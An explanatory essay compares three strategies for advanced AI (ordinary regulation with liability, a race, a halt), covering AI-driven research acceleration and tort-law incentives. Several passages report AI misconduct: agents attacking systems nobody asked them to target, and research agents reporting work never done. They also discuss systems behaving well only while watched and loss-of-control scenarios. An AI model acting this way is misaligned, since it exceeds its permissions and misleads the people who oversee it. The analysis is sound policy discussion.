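# Strategies for advanced AI: markets and liability, a race to superintelligence, or a halt

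## The three strategies and what divides them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. Governments, outside researchers and the companies themselves disagree about how to handle this effort, and most of their proposals fit one of three strategies. A country can govern AI as it governs other technologies, through markets, courts and sector regulators. It can try to build superhuman AI before any rival does. Or it can join other countries in stopping development until there is good evidence that it can continue safely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) divided the field similarly, into "hands-off", "monopoly" and "moratorium" strategies, and then rejected all three in favour of their own.

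### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training one takes many thousands of specialised chips. *Compute* means computing power, measured in chips or in the operations they perform. It matters to policy because chips are physical objects that governments can find, and the largest data centres are visible in satellite photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the strategic importance of AI chips to that of uranium in the nuclear era.

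*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. One program that earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same targets forever instead of finishing the race. The same kind of failure could cause serious harm in a system that can write software, break into computers and mislead the people who check it.

Two terms describe how far AI might go. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Because the first term refers to effects and the second to ability, a person can expect one without the other. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order, signed by President Trump on 29 September 2026, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"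 in US government usage. In American official documents since then, "super intelligence" covers all AI.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. It is *full* when no human takes part. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine running 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which on paper equals the labour of a million researchers. Their argument needs far less than this, since a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

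Some of this has begun. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has proved highly proficient at finding flaws in existing software. However, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the gap is widening between tasks with checkable answers, where progress is rapid, and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier systems write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

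### What each strategy proposes

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, gives the fullest statement of the ordinary-technology strategy. Under this strategy, the government applies existing law sector by sector, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices, and writes new rules when AI enters another area where mistakes could do serious harm. It also funds research on risks and requires developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more. Developers may build and sell what they like, or even publish a model for anyone to download. Courts may hold them liable for harm, though Narayanan and Kapoor see limits to liability where nobody can establish what caused an injury. The strategy relies on two safeguards. The first is slow *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through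 firms, professions and institutions, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades, with people keeping control of important decisions throughout. The second is *resilience*, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, which comes from many separate defences. They reject *nonproliferation*, the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands, because it creates single points of failure. Their position is much more interventionist than the hands-off one that Hendrycks and colleagues attack, whose supporters oppose even safety testing and would sell chips to any buyer who can pay.

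In the race strategy, the government protects its country's AI companies from theft, keeps advanced chips from rivals and may end up running the work itself as a *national project*. Barnett and Scher (2025) oppose this strategy but describe how it might go in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Developers inside the project push towards superintelligence as fast as they can, probably by automating AI research first. Hostile states and terrorists lose access to powerful AI. The strategy then depends on staying ahead. If the finished system does what its makers want, its owner gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and can shut down competing projects before someone more reckless or hostile completes one. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,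 has suggested a Manhattan Project for advanced AI.

Under a *halt*, governments jointly forbid frontier development and monitor the world's compute to prevent cheating. Their agreement sets a danger line, and developers may not train or deploy systems above it. This keeps dangerous systems from being built while, supporters hope, researchers learn how to build them safely, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades. A halt is a *pause* if it has an intended end, a *moratorium* if it lasts until some condition is met, and a *ban* if it has no set end. The best-known demand is for a moratorium. A statement from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, with 71,390 signatures, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developing it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for doing so. Barnett and Scher concede that the political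 will for a halt is missing today, and they ask governments to start by building an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop if they later choose to.

Two more positions came out of this dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to deter one another from any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Amodei argues for *pacing*, which means continuing development but slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

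### The four harms

Barnett and Scher judge strategies by how much they risk four outcomes, and on balance they find a halt the least dangerous.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems pursuing their own goals take power away from humanity, which Barnett and Scher think would probably end in extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues say this could happen if armies and companies come to depend so heavily on automated decisions that nobody can take them back, if somebody releases a dangerous system on purpose, or if automated AI research accidentally advances faster than its safeguards. *Misuse* means people causing catastrophic damage with AI, through malice or carelessness, for instance by engineering a pathogen or disabling a power grid. *War* here means a conflict between great powers over AI, which might start when a state bombs a rival's data centres because it fears falling behind. *Entrenched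 authoritarian power* means that a regime uses AI to watch its population and intimidate its neighbours so thoroughly that nobody can ever remove it.

Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Putting all powerful AI under a single government keeps it from terrorists but gives that government the power to become tyrannical. Making it widely available reduces the risk of tyranny but gives terrorists access too.

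Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the list. They argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that if AI is an ordinary technology, then inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press deserve more attention than a catastrophe caused by runaway AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk and think it is pointless to estimate its probability, because there is no record of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. That is a fair objection to confident percentages, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, and governments still have to choose a policy.

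### The questions of fact

People who share the same fears still back different strategies, because they answer five questions differently.

Barnett and Scher think that AI capable of catastrophe will arrive within years or decades, possibly in the 2020s, and that the step from roughly human to superhuman ability will take less than ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such a fast takeoff and find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. The recent evidence is hard to interpret. Amodei, who reports acceleration, can see inside a leading developer but also sells its products. The rejected research papers show a real weakness, but only in the systems that Kapoor and colleagues tested, and the team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

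A second uncertainty is the difficulty of alignment. If it takes decades, as Barnett and Scher suspect it may, nobody wins a race, because a misaligned superintelligence would be equally deadly whether an American or a Chinese laboratory built it. Amodei is more hopeful, believing that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. They point out that organisations try new systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones, so a system that misbehaves gets shut down early. That works well when a system fails openly, but if it behaves until the stakes are high, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on better detection methods and on defences outside the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that developers cannot safely rehearse the later stages of recursive self-improvement at full scale.

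The strategies also rest on different assumptions about how quickly AI capability turns into power. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figures are old, but the distinction between trying a tool and reorganising work around it still holds. That distinction applies less to armies. The weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, such as a cyberweapon that cripples a country's infrastructure or sensors that expose submarines at sea, are conjectures, but if they worked, a single military could adopt them without waiting for hospitals and law firms to change how they work.

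The race strategy depends more than the others on whether a lead lasts. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's own estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Attempts to keep a capability exclusive have not worked well either. Klare recounts that Anthropic and the US government at first restricted access to Claude Mythos, but experts soon concluded that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar abilities or would have them shortly. A short lead could still be decisive if recursive self-improvement is fast. If it made progress ten times faster, a country that started six months early would make five years' progress at the old rate before its rival began, provided the rival did not steal the results.

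The last question is whether states can verify each other's conduct. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification toothless, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work. Barnett and Scher answer that frontier training needs so many chips that inspectors could monitor it, though they admit this could change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect monitoring data centres to become less and less practical as training gets cheaper. If they are right, a halt would be hard to enforce, and deterrence by sabotage would be difficult too, since a state cannot sabotage a project it has not noticed.

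### Governments and companies mix the strategies

The United States government is racing other countries for the lead in AI while regulating it lightly at home. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* announces a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) explains that Trump regards minimal regulation as the way to win it. A proposed federal framework would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Racing and light regulation fit together reasonably well as a way to move fast. But private companies still build the AI, so the government lacks the central control that a national project would bring, and the administration has begun to fill that gap with voluntary reviews and commitments.

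Anthropic mixes the strategies differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, which is the central premise of the race strategy. Yet he also asks Congress to pass laws slowing frontier AI development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would also keep chip export controls and leave companies open to civil liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and so draws others into the race, even if it sets a good example on safety.

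### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

The history of the open letters comes from thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Klare covers American policy up to the summer of 2026.

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments.
- Later in 2023: the Center for AI Safety issues a letter acknowledging a risk of human extinction from AI.
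- 23 January 2025: Trump orders officials to end the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced models.
- July 2025: the White House releases its action plan for winning the AI race.
- 22 October 2025: a group including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports.
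- February 2026: Anthropic and the US Defense Department fall out over limits on military use of Claude.
- 2 June 2026: Trump authorises a voluntary government review of frontier models before release.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing after OpenAI's agents attack computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and Trump rejects a slowdown.
- 29 September 2026: six technology executives sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, listed in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.
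- October 2026: Trump announces a federal Super Intelligence Force to keep the country ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Trump tells Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of AI, in the report of Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and OpenAI's leaders propose flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed humans, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.
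- Early December 2026: companies that signed the Accord agree to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz.

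## The case for treating AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so in calling AI normal they are not predicting that it will matter little. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay they even accept that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. They deny that capability turns quickly into power over the world. Their argument has four premises:

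1. A new AI method changes society only after developers have turned it into applications and people and organisations have adopted them.
2. Each of these stages has its own speed limit, so the whole process takes decades.
3. People and organisations can therefore keep control of AI as it spreads.
4. Since nobody can foresee every harm, governments should build resilience and not depend on nonproliferation.

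Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reduce the case to the claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, and that society therefore gets many chances to intervene. They apply this even to AI that improves its own design, because many of the limits on what a system can do lie outside the system.

### Why the spread of AI should take decades

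The main historical evidence is the electrification of factories. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul A. David's finding that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos were widespread but their benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics. Owners gained little by electrifying an existing factory. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole layout around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers, which industries had to learn to do by experiment. This one precedent can't settle how long AI will take, though, especially since software doesn't require new buildings.

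"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a program can be made available to every worker in a day without changing how any of them work. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But that comparison ignores how much more a computer cost than a chatbot and how many hours people spent using each. In August 2024, generative AI took up so few working hours that the estimated gain in labour productivity was only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

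The wider economy still looked ordinary in May 2026, when Kapoor and Narayanan answered the writer Derek Thompson in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson agreed with them that growth was average, that unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. These conditions fit Kapoor and Narayanan's theory, but a fast transformation might look similar in its first years.

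The limits are stricter where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This clue was available in old patient records, but on a live ward doctors prescribe those antibiotics only after someone suspects the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor think such errors, which are hard to find in a complex model, help explain why most software for judging criminal or insurance risk still uses simple, decades-old statistical methods. The example is also awkward for them, because hospitals were already using the tool when it failed.

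Some learning also has to happen in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving, which yields better data. But this process took over two decades because every round put people at risk. In many other industries, the know-how is unwritten or firms won't share their data, so developers have to learn each sector separately, and sometimes each company.

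### How people would keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI systems with people who are also using AI, whereas discussions of superintelligence usually compare them with unaided people. They doubt that an AI system alone would be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. Chess is an exception, because a human partner is too slow to add much. In the few other jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the overall system. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a system would be less able to escape supervision by persuading its supervisors.

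Proponents of treating AI as an ordinary technology would control it with methods from safety engineering and computer security: audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and permissions that give a system access only to what its task requires. They don't want a human to approve every action, since the approver soon stops checking or loses business to a less careful competitor. More and more human work would consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

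Companies have a commercial reason to supervise AI properly, because unreliable products lose customers, and regulators can add inspections, labels or liability where that isn't enough. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Cruise, which deployed self-driving cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. With social media, by contrast, researchers still argue about which harms recommendation algorithms cause, so companies faced few consequences for neglecting safety and regulators acted late. The third premise therefore looks strongest for AI that fails visibly, as self-driving cars do. It is weaker for systems whose damage is spread thinly across society, or which behave well only while someone is checking.

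### Resilience against nonproliferation

A harmful request to an AI model often looks the same as a harmless one. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password may ask for a persuasive email, just as a marketing department might, and only the criminal knows how the email fits into the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. To guard against biological weapons, they would have suppliers screen orders for synthetic biological material and track access to dangerous substances.

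They also think that nonproliferation would do harm if AI turns out to be ordinary. When many applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a restricted model leaked, the policy would fail immediately, and society would have neglected its other defences. The few permitted developers would face less competition, and only their own researchers could study the strongest models closely enough for some kinds of safety work. The state would also restrict what people may build because of a danger that many citizens can reasonably doubt.

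Much of the resilience programme would be useful whatever AI becomes. It includes early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who want to use AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that two of their proposals, publishing models openly and spreading authority among many regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models, because no government can recall a file that people all over the world have downloaded.

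In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how much justification a government needs before it restricts AI. They call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on this scale, and they regard export controls on chips as modest. Real nonproliferation would rank much higher. Rivals can match a frontier capability within months, so a government that wanted to contain it would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and probably license each release. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions,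 and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, which made nuclear nonproliferation at least partly enforceable. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, compare AI chips to enriched uranium. Chips are a bottleneck for a developer trying to reach the frontier first, who needs a vast number of them, but they become less of one as better methods and hardware lower the cost of reproducing the same capability. Chip controls can therefore give governments time, which Kapoor and Narayanan want them to use to build resilience.

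In their restatement of November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure it. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They reject the belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, which they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also reject the opposite assumption, that existing professions and rules are fixed. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to find ways to make trials faster. This is in some tension with their safety argument, because reforms that speed up useful adoption also leave less time to adjust.

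### How fast AI research is accelerating

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has produced the most direct evidence on the speed of invention. It spent about 11 weeks, ending in late October 2026, studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research, though it was very unsure of that number.

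The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate, based on benchmark scores alone, that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and METR warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine the evidence properly, because Anthropic redacted parts of the study. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a road map. Still, METR had access to results for unreleased models, and it found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

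Doubling the pace of the work falls far short of removing people from it. In the response in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers mostly use it as an assistant. In informal polls, they guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual researchers doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

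Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain the difference between the two speeds. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If half of AI research ran a hundred times faster, the whole would run only 1.98 times faster. If nine tenths did, it would run about nine times faster. METR's doubling is therefore consistent with a lasting bottleneck, but it could equally be an early point on the way to much faster progress, depending on whether AI takes over the remaining human tasks.

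OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for running finished models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

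New ideas still came mainly from people. The OpenAI researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited humans with every central idea in their work on GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage for long.

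### Where AI agents still fail at research

Standard benchmarks reveal little about whether an agent can choose a good question or recognise a dead end. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, computing power for experiments and access to the open web. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would conference submissions, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

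The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken. They rejected these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half their credit unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the failures recurred.

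Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known views could have influenced the trial, so they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

An October test by the research group Epoch AI points the same way. Owen and Bye (2026) asked in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one method, and an agent might do better on another.

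Outside AI research, *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a larger test with scientists from US national laboratories. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check and would have misled a trusting reader, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records. Such failures support the claim that people remain necessary, but they also make supervision more laborious, because someone has to check what the agent did.

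### Could AI research escape the limits?

AI may spread faster inside AI companies than electricity did in factories, where a comparable change took decades. AI companies' employees build the technology, know how it works, can test many improvements automatically and don't need a regulator's permission to use it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Infobae reports that agents worked 11 times as many hours per researcher as in May.

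*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, concludes from METR's findings that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is more a warning than a forecast, because it assumes that AI will soon acquire the judgement that agents lacked in the trials, and a year of faster progress on easily checked tasks isn't much evidence of that. However, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in this conclusion.

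Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their argument holds even if AI methods are invented arbitrarily fast, because the effects still depend on deployment. Progress might also be slowed by shortages of computing power or by the need for real-world experiments. The point about deployment is persuasive for hospitals, schools and most offices, but less so for the developers themselves, because Anthropic's staff already work with models that no customer can use. A system that writes code and runs experiments inside a company is deployed, even if the company never sells it. If it escaped human control there, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection, which is the main reason for wanting to slow self-improvement itself.

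### Attackers do not wait for institutions

A criminal doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a safety regulator before using AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the May 2026 essay, and say that their case on misuse rests instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They are fairly optimistic about computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems.

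In the early years of the internet, before security improved, worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they accept that restricting access to the strongest systems may help in the short run. For biological weapons, they rely on later obstacles, since an attacker who has the information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

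Defences, like AI itself, have to spread through institutions. A hospital needs money, staff and time to repair its systems, so the slow diffusion that protects workers from sudden change can also leave the hospital exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience takes new laws, public money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, on which both sides of the dispute agree. Their strategy could work, but much of the protection it depends on does not yet exist.

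### Whether light regulation would last

Barnett and Scher doubt that light-touch regulation is stable. They expect governments to become much more involved in AI development once it matters to military and economic power. A country that begins by treating AI as an ordinary technology could therefore end up running a national AI project.

The original essay doesn't fully answer this, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. They argue that countries have little reason to race each other in deploying unsafe civilian AI, since most accidents would hurt their own people. They compare this with nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. The comparison is sensible for a hospital tool or a delivery robot, but it doesn't apply to a system that could disable an enemy's defences, which is the kind that would draw a government in.

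Events in 2026 give Barnett and Scher some support. The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a worrying example of state control over AI companies. Trump later announced the Super Intelligence Force. But Washington has still relied largely on voluntary commitments. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

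## How liability is meant to control AI risk

Most of the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want would require new laws and public money. But anyone injured by an AI system can already sue under tort law, which lets people recover compensation from whoever is responsible for harming them. Some scholars want tort law to be the main way of governing frontier AI, while others would use it only alongside regulation.

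### How the prospect of damages makes a developer careful

A company that releases a powerful AI model keeps the profits, but other people bear much of the risk. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and a company that doesn't have to pay for it will usually take too much risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. He favors liability because AI's risks are hard to measure in advance, but victims can often trace an injury to a specific system. For climate change he would prefer a tax, because economists can estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a flood to a particular power station.

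Liability also requires less foresight from the government. An agency that sets safety rules must decide in advance which precautions are worth their cost, although developers understand the technology better than it does. Its rules can also go out of date. An article in Lawfare gives the example of compulsory audits for models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models that reach the same dangerous capabilities through better design. Under liability, the developer has to foresee the danger and choose its own precautions. A court judges those precautions only after something has gone wrong, when it can also consider what the failure revealed.

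*Negligence* means liability only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Lawyers and economists often define reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A company owes others a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, and *P* × *L* is the probability of the loss it averts multiplied by the size of that loss.

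Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The expected loss falls from $100 million to $20 million. Because the safeguard prevents $80 million in expected losses for $50 million, leaving it out would be negligent. A developer that expected to pay for the disaster would buy the safeguard even if no regulator required it.

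### When a company cannot pay

Now suppose the developer's assets are worth only $2 billion. It can't lose more than it has, so the safeguard reduces its expected payment from $20 million to $4 million. The safeguard costs $50 million and saves only $16 million, so a company that cares only about money will skip it. Such a company is *judgment-proof*, meaning it can't pay for the harm it might cause, so liability doesn't fully deter it. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of this effect.

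The problem can get worse after an accident. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company facing a ruinous lawsuit has little left to lose. It may gamble on an even riskier project in the hope of earning enough to survive. For an AI developer, that could mean racing faster towards superintelligence.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

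Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took care. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even if everyone is careful. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for putting advanced AI in the same category. Product liability mixes strict liability with negligence. Courts use some tests that weigh a design's risks against its benefits, much as in negligence cases, and others based on whether the product was as safe as consumers could expect.

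| | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this failure caused the injury | The product was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The dangerous activity caused the injury |
| Where it applies | Almost any conduct that creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm | Products that a business sells or distributes | Activities that a court or legislature has classed as abnormally dangerous |
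| Effect on care | The developer takes the precautions a court would demand | The developer makes the design as safe as a court would demand | The developer takes every precaution that saves it more than it costs |
| Effect on activity | Weak, because a careful developer doesn't pay for the remaining harm | Depends on which test the court uses | Strong, because the developer pays for the remaining harm too |

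The last row matters when some risk remains after every sensible precaution. In the example, the safeguard leaves an expected loss of $20 million. If the model would earn $60 million before these costs, a careful developer makes $10 million under negligence and releases it. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $10 million, assuming it could pay for a disaster, so it would not release the model. That is better for society, provided the developer can charge for all the benefits the model brings to others.

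Weil thinks negligence law is poorly suited to AI because a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. There may be no known precaution when a model behaves in ways science can't yet predict, and he says in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) that existing law doesn't count refusing to build the system as one. Ramakrishnan disagrees. Courts have held that a drug company can breach its duty of care simply by selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use, and a jury is unlikely to excuse a developer for releasing a model it didn't know how to make safe. But the drug cases concern dangers the seller knew or should have known about, so they fit less well where experts dispute whether the danger exists.

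Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence can be expensive to prove, since the developers hold the evidence and employ many of the experts. He would let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child's suicide, without further evidence of what the company did wrong. He would also extend the duty of care, because negligence law now covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. A customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent, for example, may have no remedy under negligence law.

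He argues that strict liability can work worse than negligence when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. For example, a company worth less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability the company loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Negligence gives it a reason to choose the safer release, which would improve its chances of convincing a jury that it took reasonable care.

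This advantage has limits, as another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows. A developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion in harm. It can reduce the risk to 1% for $10 million, 0.5% for $50 million, or 0.1% for $200 million. If a court would not hold it liable if it chose the middle option, spending the extra $40 million saves it $50 million in expected damages. The safest option costs $190 million more than the cheapest but still can't save the company more than $50 million, so the company would reject it even though the Hand formula requires it.

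### Weil's proposal: damages for near-misses

Weil would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. Nobody can collect damages after a big enough catastrophe, so he would make developers pay punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

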